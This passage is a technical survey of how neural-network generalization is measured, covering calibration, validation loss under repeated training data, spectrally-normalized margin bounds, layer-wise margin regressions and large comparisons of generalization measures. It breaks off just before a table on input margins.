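Even an overconfident network is usually less confident when it is wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect test predictions. Its main statistic, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random scores would give 50%.

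| Test data | Test error | AUROC | Mean confidence in wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.69% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

Confidence thus ranked predictions well by how likely they were to be correct, but was a poor estimate of the probability itself. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 80%, which would be reasonable for a group of predictions that were 80% correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel also fed random noise to their digit classifier, and its mean confidence was 91%. A confidence histogram without labels therefore doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

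### Calibration in later architectures

Some accurate networks do not show the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use convolutions, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Within most families, larger networks had lower test error but higher expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling.

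The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference in calibration between model families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, the three versions had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Longer pretraining made networks more accurate but less well calibrated.

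Some newer networks are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older vision transformer. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the older transformer's to 2.1%.

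ConvNeXt's higher ECE is therefore not evidence that it overfitted more than the transformer. Reporting mean confidence minus accuracy alongside the ECE would show whether each model was overconfident or underconfident. How architectures rank on calibration also depends on the data. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four medical image datasets.

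### Language models trained on repeated text

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its validation loss is the mean log loss on the tokens of held-out text. Developers used to train mostly on text that was new to the model, but a shortage of good text has increased interest in repeating it for many epochs. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained small models with repeated passes over 10 to 100 million tokens. Validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling.

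*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) examined what such a rise means for a model's answers. Most of the paper concerns models that fill in masked tokens, but this experiment used an ordinary next-token model with one billion parameters. They trained it for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The model's answer is the option whose text has the lowest log loss, so only the ranking of the options' losses matters.

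After validation loss began to rise, the loss on the correct options rose too, but the loss on the incorrect options rose faster. For example, suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 2.6 on a correct option and from 2.5 to 3.4 on an incorrect one. The model now assigns a lower probability to both, but the gap in favor of the correct option has grown from 0.5 to 0.8. In the experiment, the gap kept widening for the rest of training, and benchmark accuracy could keep improving until the end.

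The accuracy results are stronger evidence than the average difference in loss between the options. When two options are single tokens that follow the same text, the difference between their losses equals the difference between their logits, so doubling the logits doubles the loss difference without changing any answer. The average difference can also grow because the model becomes more confident on questions it already answers correctly, which doesn't change accuracy either.

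The improvement has limits. In another experiment, Ni and colleagues trained next-token models on the same one billion tokens for 96 epochs, and increasing the models' size from one to eight billion parameters lowered their benchmark performance. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at around 50 epochs and then dropped sharply as validation loss began to rise.

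Fine-tuning can follow either pattern. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained language models on worked solutions. They fixed the number of training steps at 51,200, so more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. The table shows mean accuracy across two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of science questions, as well as the share of training tokens each model predicted correctly.

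| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B: accuracy | Olmo3-7B: training tokens correct | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: training tokens correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% | 76.6% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% | 96.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100.0% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Gains levelled off once the models had nearly memorized their training tokens, even as validation loss continued to rise. Olmo3-7B then held its accuracy, while Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its best score. Part of the early gain came from completing more answers, since an unfinished answer cannot score. Olmo3-7B completed 24% of its answers after one epoch and about 89% after 32 epochs.

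Validation loss is still useful for many comparisons between language models. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a nearly linear relationship between validation loss and benchmark performance across its models. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven methods of altering repeated text beat the baseline in both validation loss and mean accuracy, but the model with the lowest loss was not the most accurate. The relationship can depend on the test data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compared checkpoints of a model. On data like the training set, performance improved as loss fell, with a correlation of −0.94. On data of a different kind, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses.

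### Interpreting a rise in test loss

If test loss rises while training loss is flat or falling, the network is overfitting as measured by loss. If training loss is also rising, the cause may be unstable training. A rise in test loss means the network's probabilities predict new labels less well, which matters to anyone who uses them to weigh risks or decide when to ask a person. Test error shows whether the predicted labels have also become less accurate.

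Recomputing the test loss after temperature scaling removes the effect of the overall logit scale. In the earlier 100-item example, this removes the whole rise in test loss. If the loss still rises after scaling, the network may have become worse at telling the classes apart. Berta and colleagues caution that a single temperature doesn't remove every kind of miscalibration, so some of the remaining rise may be a calibration problem.

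Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, applied this method to CIFAR-10 images with three sets of labels from human annotators, in which about 0%, 17% and 40% of the labels were wrong. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on each set for 100 epochs. Test loss overfitted more severely than test error, and the mismatch grew with the share of wrong labels. Temperature scaling realigned the two curves, and with the noisiest labels the best temperature increased during training.

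With 40% wrong labels, however, the network's predictions also became worse. Its test error was lowest at around epoch 5 and had risen by epoch 50. Temperature scaling cannot change this error, but averaging the network's weights over the epochs kept it falling between epochs 5 and 50. Ranjan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing when to stop training only after applying whatever scaling or averaging the final model will use.

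## The margin distribution on the training set and why it must be normalized

Unlike the gaps in loss and confidence, the margin distribution requires no test data. To build it, a researcher computes the output margin of every training example, then either plots the margins as a histogram or smoothed curve, or sorts them from smallest to largest and plots margin against rank. Once a network fits every label, all the margins are positive and training accuracy is 100%, but the distribution still shows how many examples have small margins.

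Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet by stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, no regularization and the same settings for every dataset. The margins for true and random CIFAR-10 labels differed only after normalization, when the random-label margins were closer to zero. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) later reversed this result by constraining the weights and setting different target margins for the two kinds of label.

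### Spectral complexity

The measure of scale starts from the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so if the product of the layers' spectral norms is K, moving the input of a ReLU network by a distance d moves the logits by at most Kd and the margin by at most 2Kd. With a margin of 12 and K = 3, the input must move by at least 2 before the prediction can change. With K = 300, a move of 0.02 might be enough. Two networks with the same raw margin can therefore differ greatly in how far the input must move to change the prediction.

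Spectral complexity, R, multiplies this product by a correction factor. For a network with L layers,

R = (ρ₁s₁ × … × ρ_L s_L) × ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix, and ρᵢ limits how much the layer's nonlinearity can stretch distances (it is 1 for a ReLU). The term bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors, taken after subtracting a fixed reference matrix from the weight matrix. The reference matrix is zero for AlexNet. For a residual network, the identity matrix is a sensible choice because of the residual connections.

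Bartlett and colleagues also tracked the product of spectral norms during training. It correlated closely with the gap between test and training error, while the Euclidean norm of the weights did not. However, the product kept growing after the gap levelled off, and dividing it by the margins removed that growth.

### The bound, term by term

The normalization comes from a theorem that limits a network's test error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every network of the given form and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

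test error ≤ (share of training margins at or below γ) + Õ(‖X‖R ln(W)/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

- Test error is the probability of misclassifying a new example from the same source.
- The threshold γ involves a trade-off. Raising it shrinks the term that contains R, but more training examples then count as errors. Because the bound holds for every γ at once, a researcher can pick the best value after training.
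- The training set has n examples, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖/n equals B/√n, so the term shrinks like 1/√n as long as R and γ stay fixed.
- W is the largest dimension of any layer or of the input. It appears only inside a logarithm.
- δ is the allowed probability of an unrepresentative training set. For δ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the last square root is just under 0.01.
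- The symbol Õ hides constant factors and further logarithms.

The normalized margin of an example is its raw margin divided by R‖X‖/n. Setting γ = qR‖X‖/n turns the term with R into ln(W)/q, which is the same for any two networks with the same architecture. The bound is then smaller for the network with the smaller share of normalized margins at or below q, so a distribution further to the right gives a better guarantee.

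The published plots use a slightly different R, in which bᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Bartlett and colleagues tried both versions and found a negligible difference.

### Doubling the weights

A small ReLU network without bias terms shows how the normalization works. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes. The first layer multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by 1, and the second layer outputs the hidden values unchanged as logits. For the input (3, 2), the logits are 6 and 2. Suppose the class with logit 6 is correct.

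| Quantity | Original network | Both layers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 6 and 2 | 24 and 8 |
| Raw margin | 4 | 16 |
| Log loss | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |
| Spectral norms | 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| Correction factor | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Spectral complexity R | 9.87 | 39.46 |
| Raw margin divided by R | 0.405 | 0.405 |

Doubling the weights in both layers multiplies every logit, and therefore every margin, by four. The product of the spectral norms also quadruples. The correction factor stays the same because it depends only on the ratios bᵢ/sᵢ, and doubling a layer doubles both bᵢ and sᵢ. The data factor ‖X‖/n doesn't involve the weights, so the full normalized margin is unchanged.

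Doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the other changes neither the logits nor R. This is exactly true only if the network has no bias terms and the reference matrices are zero.

### Other datasets, longer training and weight decay

Normalization also lets researchers compare margins across datasets. Bartlett and colleagues found that margins were generally much larger on MNIST, where many methods reach about 1% test error, than on CIFAR-10. When they randomized the MNIST labels, the margins were generally smaller than those for CIFAR-10 with true labels, and slightly smaller than those for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

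Judged by its margin distribution, CIFAR-100 with its true labels looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues considered this consistent with the network's large test error on CIFAR-100. But a network trained on true CIFAR-100 labels would normally do much better than chance on new images, whereas a network trained on random labels cannot beat chance. The position of the margin distribution is therefore a poor guide to test accuracy when the datasets differ.

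During training on CIFAR-10, the normalized margin distribution stabilized even though the weights kept growing. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether ordinary training finds networks with large margins. Lyu and Li later partly answered this question with a theorem for homogeneous networks, using a different normalization based on the norm of all the weights together.

Adding weight decay did not visibly shift the margin distribution to the right. That fits the view of Zhang and colleagues that regularization improves test error only slightly.

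Noise also tends to change predictions more often on images with small margins. When Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the smallest margins, 5.86% of the predictions changed. The same noise changed 0.04% of predictions on images with large margins.

### Numerical size of the bound

The theorem does not give a usable estimate of test error. An upper bound on an error rate is vacuous if it exceeds 1, since no error rate can be higher. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) surveys existing bounds and lists this one as numerically large and growing exponentially with depth. The growth comes from the product of the layers' spectral norms, which for ten layers is 1,024 if each norm is 2 and 59,049 if each is 3.

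*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) derives a similar bound from how much random noise can be added to the weights before the margins change too much. Its proof is simpler, but the final version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues is never worse. The paper also compares both bounds with an older one that scales like dh/√n for a network of depth d and width h trained on n examples. For five layers of 1,024 units and the 60,000 MNIST training images, dh/√n is about 21, before constants and logarithms. Even under favourable assumptions, the norm-based bounds improve on the older one only if the weight matrices have special structure, such as many similar units or many weights near zero.

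Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, described almost all existing bounds as vacuous for current deep-learning tasks. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks while varying seven settings, such as width, depth and batch size. Networks that scored higher on a complexity measure based on the product of spectral norms tended to have smaller generalization gaps, and this negative correlation was strong. A bound based on this product can therefore rank networks in the wrong order as well as being numerically vacuous.

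In norm-based bounds for transformers, the leading factor can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, proved bounds that adapt to all the singular values of each matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. For a family of small BERT language models, the leading factors in these bounds grew more slowly with depth and width than in an earlier norm-based bound. This comparison of growth does not show that the new bounds are below 1.

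### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter raised an objection that would apply even if the constants were small. More training data usually lowers test error, so a bound that explains generalization should fall too. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They stopped training once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10, which kept the margins comparable. They evaluated the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues. The table shows the effect of using 16 times as much data, calculated from the bounds' growth rates. Batch size is the number of examples in each training step.

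| Batch size | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls by a factor of 3.3 | rise by a factor of 6.6 |
| 32 | falls by a factor of 3.4 | fall by a factor of 1.9 |

With a batch size of 1, the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples, n, so the bounds grew despite the division by √n. Replacing the margin threshold of 10 with the median margin did not stop this growth. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly lowered test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

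Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the method behind these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and test error for a whole set of classifiers at once. They prove that this approach can fail even when the set contains only classifiers that training produces, all with low test error.

The simplest example is a linear classifier with two classes. Each input has a few useful coordinates that identify the class and a very large number of noise coordinates. After one training step, the useful coordinates contribute 4 to every margin. The weights on the noise coordinates are a sum of the noise in the training examples, so each training example's own noise adds about 32 to its margin. The noise in a new example is nearly unrelated to these weights and adds almost nothing. Training margins are therefore about 36 and test margins about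 4, but nearly all test predictions are still correct.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the margins to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole altered set wrong. The altered set is exactly as likely a random sample as the original, so a uniform bound has to cover the classifier's error on both. The classifier's true error is close to 0 and its error on the altered set is 1, so the bound must be close to 1.

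Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They did not show that it occurs in every deep network, or determine whether uniform bounds can work when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

The linear example also shows that training margins can be much larger than test margins without harming accuracy. In the MNIST networks, the mean training margin exceeded the mean test margin, but the difference shrank as the training set grew and was well below 10 for large sets.

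The objection is a strong reason not to compare bounds across training sets of different sizes or networks trained with different batch sizes. It applies less to the AlexNet comparison of true and random CIFAR-10 labels, because the training settings and number of images were the same for both.

### The area under the margin curve

A researcher who only wants to rank networks can summarize the margin distribution without computing a generalization bound. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (Banburski, De La Torre and colleagues, 2021) sorted the training examples by normalized margin and measured the area under the resulting curve. The area over all the examples, divided by their number, is the mean normalized margin.

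They divided the margins by the product of the layers' norms, which is a simpler normalization than spectral complexity. Some of their networks used batch normalization, which standardizes the values inside a layer and then rescales them with learned factors. The scale of the preceding weights then has no effect on the output, so for these networks they used the norms of the learned factors and of the last layer.

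Banburski and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks to distinguish cars from birds in CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images. The networks had the same architecture and training settings but differed in the standard deviation of their initial weights, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. The researchers sorted the networks into ten groups of ten and compared group averages, using a margin cutoff of 0.1. Groups with a larger area under the margin distribution curve had lower test error. Networks with more examples near the smallest margin had higher test error on average.

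Results averaged over ten networks don't show how well the area predicts the error of a single network. The initial scale may also have changed both the area and the test error without either affecting the other. Jiang and colleagues warned in 2019 against drawing conclusions from experiments that vary only one or two settings. Other researchers fit a regression that predicts the gap from several statistics of the distribution.

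Banburski and colleagues also tested how much the examples with large margins matter. After a network had fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they continued training it on only the 200 with the smallest margins. In the best cases, test performance dropped by 0.18% for a small convolutional network and 0.11% for a DenseNet-BC network, but with other learning rates and batch sizes it dropped by more than 20% for both. Which examples had small margins depended on the random starting weights. Two car-and-bird networks with similar test errors shared only 63% of their 200 lowest-margin images.

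### Normalized cross-entropy

In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) normalized the network before computing its log loss. They divided each layer's weights by the layer's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In a ReLU network, this divides all the logits by the same positive number, as temperature scaling does. The normalized cross-entropy is the log loss of the rescaled network.

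To get networks with different test errors, they trained some first on partly random labels and then on the true ones. In other experiments they varied the scale of the initial weights. All the networks fitted their training labels. Their training and test losses showed no clear relationship before normalization, but the relationship was nearly linear afterward. The table gives the fitted lines for three-layer networks. R² is the share of the variation in test loss that the line accounts for, and the last column is calculated from the slope.

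| Networks | Slope | Intercept | R² | ln 10 × (1 − slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first trained on partly random labels | 0.836 | 0.377 | 0.9998 | 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10, true labels only | 0.812 | 0.433 | 0.966 | 0.434 |
| CIFAR-10, true labels only or random labels only | 0.964 | 0.084 | 0.9999 | 0.082 |
| MNIST, different initial scales | 1.008 | −0.017 | 1.0000 | −0.017 |

Liao and colleagues took the closeness of the two losses, and especially the small intercept of 0.084, as evidence that training performance closely predicts test performance. The last column explains the intercepts more simply. Normalization makes the logits tiny. In one MNIST network, the average logit of the predicted class fell from 60.6 to 0.027. With ten classes and logits near zero, every softmax value is close to 0.1 and every loss is close to ln 10 (about 2.303). All four lines therefore pass very near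 the point where both losses equal ln 10, so the slope largely determines the intercept.

Normalized training and test losses can also be close when a network overfits severely. Suppose a normalized network gives a logit of 0.027 to the class it predicts and 0 to the other nine. Its loss is 2.278 when the prediction is right and 2.305 when it is wrong. With 100% training accuracy and 10% test accuracy, its mean losses are 2.278 and 2.303, so a 90-point accuracy gap produces a loss gap of only about 0.024. Liao and colleagues trained a network on random labels and found nearly equal normalized losses on training and test data, although its training error was zero and its test accuracy was at chance.

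The differences between networks are more informative. For logits near zero, the log loss is approximately ln 10 minus the amount by which the labelled class's logit exceeds the average logit. The normalized cross-entropy therefore works much like a mean normalized margin, except that it compares the labelled class with the average class instead of the other class with the highest logit. In the experiments, networks with lower normalized training loss had lower normalized test loss and, approximately, lower test error. For this reason, Liao and colleagues recommend monitoring the normalized loss during training, but they could not prove that the network with the lower normalized loss will make fewer mistakes.

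## Predicting the generalization gap from margin statistics

A margin distribution can rank networks, but it doesn't give the generalization gap in percentage points. Jiang and colleagues (2018) predicted the gap by fitting a regression to hundreds of networks whose gaps they had already measured. Instead of the output margin, they used distances to the decision boundary, measured at the input and at several hidden layers.

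### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of points where their logits are equal. An example's distance from it is the length of the smallest change that makes the two logits tie. Computing this distance exactly is intractable for a deep network, so the method treats the logits as linear functions near the example. If i is the labelled class and j is the class with the highest logit among the others, then

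distance ≈ (logit of i − logit of j) / ‖gradient of logit i − gradient of logit j‖.

The distance from an input to the decision boundary is about the output margin divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can change as the input moves. If the margin is 4 and falls by at most 2 per unit of movement, the boundary is about 2 units away.

The formula also works at a hidden layer, with the layer's activations replacing the input and the gradients taken with respect to those activations. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so it does not change the distance at any layer before the output.

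The scale of a hidden layer still matters, as the small ReLU network from the weight-doubling example shows. It turns the input (3, 2) into the hidden values 6 and 2, which are also its logits.

| Quantity | Original network | Both layers doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Output margin | 4 | 16 |
| Distance at the input | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Distance at the hidden layer | 2.83 | 5.66 |

Doubling the weights doubles the hidden distance without changing any prediction. To correct for this, Jiang and colleagues divide each distance by the spread of the layer's activations. To get the spread, they compute the variance of each unit over the training set, add up the variances and take the square root. Doubling the activations doubles this spread too, so the normalized distance stays the same.

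### From distances to a predicted gap

The remaining steps turn these distances into a prediction:

1. Compute the normalized distances of all correctly classified training examples at four places, the input and three evenly spaced hidden layers.
2. Summarize each of the four distributions by its median, its lower and upper quartiles, and two "fences" that mark how far it extends beyond the quartiles, leaving out extreme values. This gives 20 numbers per network.
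3. Take the logarithm of each number.
4. Predict the gap as a weighted sum of the 20 logarithms plus a constant. The weights and the constant are those that minimize the squared error over a pool of networks with known gaps.

If the prediction uses the logarithm of a statistic, doubling that statistic from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the predicted gap by the same number of points as doubling it from 1 to 2.

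Jiang and colleagues trained three pools of networks. The convolutional networks had nine layers and differed in width, dropout, weight decay, data augmentation and batch normalization. Some of them were trained with 20% of the labels wrong. The residual networks had 32 layers and differed in width, learning rate, weight decay, data augmentation and type of normalization.

| Pool | Networks | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Adjusted R² | Held-out R² |
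|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 60–90.5% | 1–35 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 83–93.5% | 6–13.5 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 12–73% | 1–75 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Adjusted R² is R² with a penalty for the number of statistics in the regression. The held-out figure is an average over ten splits, with the regression fitted on 90% of the networks and tested on the rest each time.

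R² also depends on how much the gaps vary. An average error of one point lowers R² much more when the gaps range from 6 to 13.5 points than when they range from 1 to 75. Jiang and colleagues suspected that the narrower range caused the weaker fit on the CIFAR-10 residual networks.

### Hidden layers and the output layer

They also tested versions of the method with parts changed or removed. The table gives the adjusted R² for each version. All use logarithms except the one marked otherwise.

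| Version | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 statistics | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Without dividing by the spread | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Without logarithms | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Five moments per layer instead of quartiles and fences | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Best single statistic, taken at all four layers | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Input only | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
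| First hidden layer only | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Second hidden layer only | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Third hidden layer only | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 0.73 | – | – |

Dividing by the spread of the activations helped only modestly, probably because the gradient in the denominator already removes the scale of the logits. The choice of layers mattered more. On the CIFAR-10 residual networks, no single layer exceeded 0.44, but all four together reached 0.87. On held-out networks, the best layer reached 0.33 and all four together reached 0.81.

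On the convolutional networks, the output margins did worse than any of the four layers, even though each version used five statistics. This is evidence against relying on the output layer alone, but the normalization also differed. The study divided the output margins by spectral complexity and the hidden distances by the spread of the activations. At the output layer, the distance formula reduces to the output margin divided by √2. The study does not report results for that margin divided by the spread of the logits, so the effects of layer and normalization cannot be separated. It also does not report output-margin results for residual networks, because applying spectral complexity to them requires carefully chosen reference matrices.

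The best layer also varied by dataset. It was the third hidden layer for both CIFAR-10 pools but the first for CIFAR-100, where the third had an R² of only 0.54. Picking one layer in advance therefore risks losing much of the predictive power.

### Limits of the regression

Measuring the generalization gaps of the networks in the pool requires labelled test data. Jiang and colleagues also fitted a single regression to all three pools together, with a held-out R² of 0.93. This shows that one set of regression weights can serve two datasets and two architectures. The held-out networks came from the same three pools as the networks used for fitting, so the result doesn't show whether those weights would work on a third dataset or architecture.

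The held-out figures may also be too optimistic. The researchers trained each configuration two or three times. Unless they kept these repeats in the same split, most held-out networks closely resembled a network used for fitting.

The regression weights are hard to interpret. For the first hidden layer of the CIFAR-100 networks, the weight was −14.3 on the upper quartile and +9.95 on the upper fence, so the predicted gap falls as the upper quartile increases but rises as the upper fence increases. Opposite signs are common when a regression uses closely related statistics, and such weights can change a lot from one pool to another.

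Step 1 drops misclassified training examples because a negative distance has no logarithm. In a version that kept these examples and did not take logarithms, the adjusted R² for the gap was 0.90, 0.71 and 0.93 in the three pools. Predicting test accuracy from the same statistics gave 0.91, 0.98 and 0.92. For the CIFAR-10 residual networks, the statistics predicted test accuracy much better than they predicted the gap.

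Small gaps are hard to obtain with standard settings, so the researchers in the 2018 study used strong weight decay on some networks, which reduced the gap by lowering training accuracy. They trained every network for 380 epochs, whatever its training loss. Jiang and colleagues warn in their 2019 comparison that when all networks train for the same number of epochs, some fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone can then predict the gap well. The 2018 study doesn't report a regression on training loss alone, so it is unclear how much the margins improved the prediction beyond that.

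### Large comparisons of generalization measures

The 2019 comparison avoided this problem by stopping each network once its training loss reached about 0.01. It included only measures that work on a single network without a fitted regression, so it did not test the 20-statistic method. Its main set of networks covered all 2,187 combinations of seven settings with three values each.

The study scored each measure with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance. The margin measure was the inverse of the 10th percentile of the output margins on the training set, without normalization.

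| Measure | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse output margin | 0.124 | 56% |
| Training loss | 0.149 | 57% |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 69% |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 74% |
| Spectral complexity | −0.537 | 23% |

The path norm is computed from the products of the weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness measures how little the weights have to change before the training error rises. The percentages can be calculated from τ if there are no ties.

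Output margins thus predicted the generalization gap slightly less well than the small differences in training loss that remained after stopping. The stopping rule probably contributed. An example with a loss of 0.01 has log-odds of about 4.6, so networks stopped at the same mean loss tend to have similar output margins. The result is strong evidence against raw output margins as a general measure, but only weak evidence about normalized distances at hidden layers.

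The average also combines very different results for different hyperparameters. When only the depth varied, the inverse margin had a τ of 0.758 with the generalization gap. When only the dropout rate varied, τ was −0.593, so networks with larger margins usually had larger gaps. When only weight decay varied, τ was −0.211.

For this reason, Jiang and colleagues also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results. A hypothetical measure that perfectly tracked depth and nothing else would have an overall τ of 0.362 but an average of 0.11. The inverse margin's average was 0.121, nearly the same as its overall τ.

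Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that even this average can hide consistent failures. A measure that is right nine times out of ten but always wrong about the change from four layers to five will mislead anyone choosing between those two depths. They therefore judged each measure by its worst result. Their tests compared pairs of configurations that differed only in learning rate, width, depth, training-set size or dataset, with ten networks per configuration.

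All 24 measures failed completely in at least one comparison, predicting the wrong direction for every pair of networks tested. Most measures handled changes in training-set size well, but many failed in most comparisons of depth. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after Dziugaite and colleagues removed those in which the gaps differed by less than the measurement noise.

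A worst-case standard suits a theory meant to explain generalization, but it is stricter than a practitioner needs when choosing among similar networks. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, some measures were reliable in about 90% of the comparisons. To rely on these measures, however, a practitioner would have to know in advance which comparisons fall in the other 10%.

### The 2020 competition

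Jiang, Foret and colleagues (*NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, 2020) set up a public contest on the same problem. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, meant to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. For development, they received too few sets of networks to fit a general regression. The organizers trained all networks to nearly perfect training accuracy or to a fixed loss, but test accuracy could still differ by up to 20 points between networks with the same architecture.

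The organizers scored entries by conditional mutual information, which measures how much ranking two networks by their submitted numbers reveals about which has the larger generalization gap. They computed it within groups of networks that shared settings such as depth, so an entry could not score well just by detecting those settings. A score of 0 means the ranking gives no information about which gap is larger, and 100 means it determines this completely. The score ignores direction, so a measure that ranked every pair backwards would also get 100.

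In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, the winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), tried the layer-margin method with a plain average of the statistics instead of weights fitted by regression. They also measured the margins on altered training images, either blends of two images from the same class or images with changes such as flips and different contrast.

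| Measure | CIFAR-10 task | SVHN task | Mean of the four final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of margin statistics | 1.87 | 39.95 | – |
| The same, on blended images | 1.11 | 47.33 | 13.93 |
| The same, on augmented images | 5.73 | 44.60 | 9.29 |
| Winning entry | 0.00 | 32.05 | 22.92 |

Without fitted weights, the margin statistics were informative on SVHN but almost useless on CIFAR-10, where the regression had reached 0.94. The two results are not directly comparable because the networks and scores differ, but they suggest that much of the regression's accuracy came from fitting its weights to the pool.

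The winning entry, by Natekar and Sharma, multiplied a measure of how tightly each class clusters inside the network by the error rate on blended images, and did not use margins. They argue that a network that has fitted wrong labels is likely to misclassify blends that include a mislabelled image. Their entry also scored zero on the CIFAR-10 task, so no measure in the table worked on every task.

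### Margins at the input

Margins measured at the input require no choice of layer and no normalization, because all networks trained on the same data share the same input space. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, found that ordinary input margins predicted generalization poorly on the competition's 550 networks. In several tasks, networks with larger margins had lower test accuracy.

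Their explanation is that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction that doesn't matter for real images. The border pixels of MNIST digits, for instance, are black in every training image. A network may change its prediction when those pixels brighten slightly, which gives it a small input margin, but no test digit looks like that.

They therefore searched for the boundary only along the principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. Three to eight components were enough for each dataset. The distance formula then requires projecting the gradient difference onto those components before taking its length. In the small ReLU network, the gradient difference at the input is (2, −1). If the search can change only the first input, the distance is 4/2 = 2 instead of 1.79. Because the linear approximation can be inaccurate, the method takes a small step toward the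 estimated boundary, recalculates, and repeats until the distance settles.

The table shows Kendall's τ between the mean margin and test accuracy. The means over the final tasks are calculated from the published per-task results.

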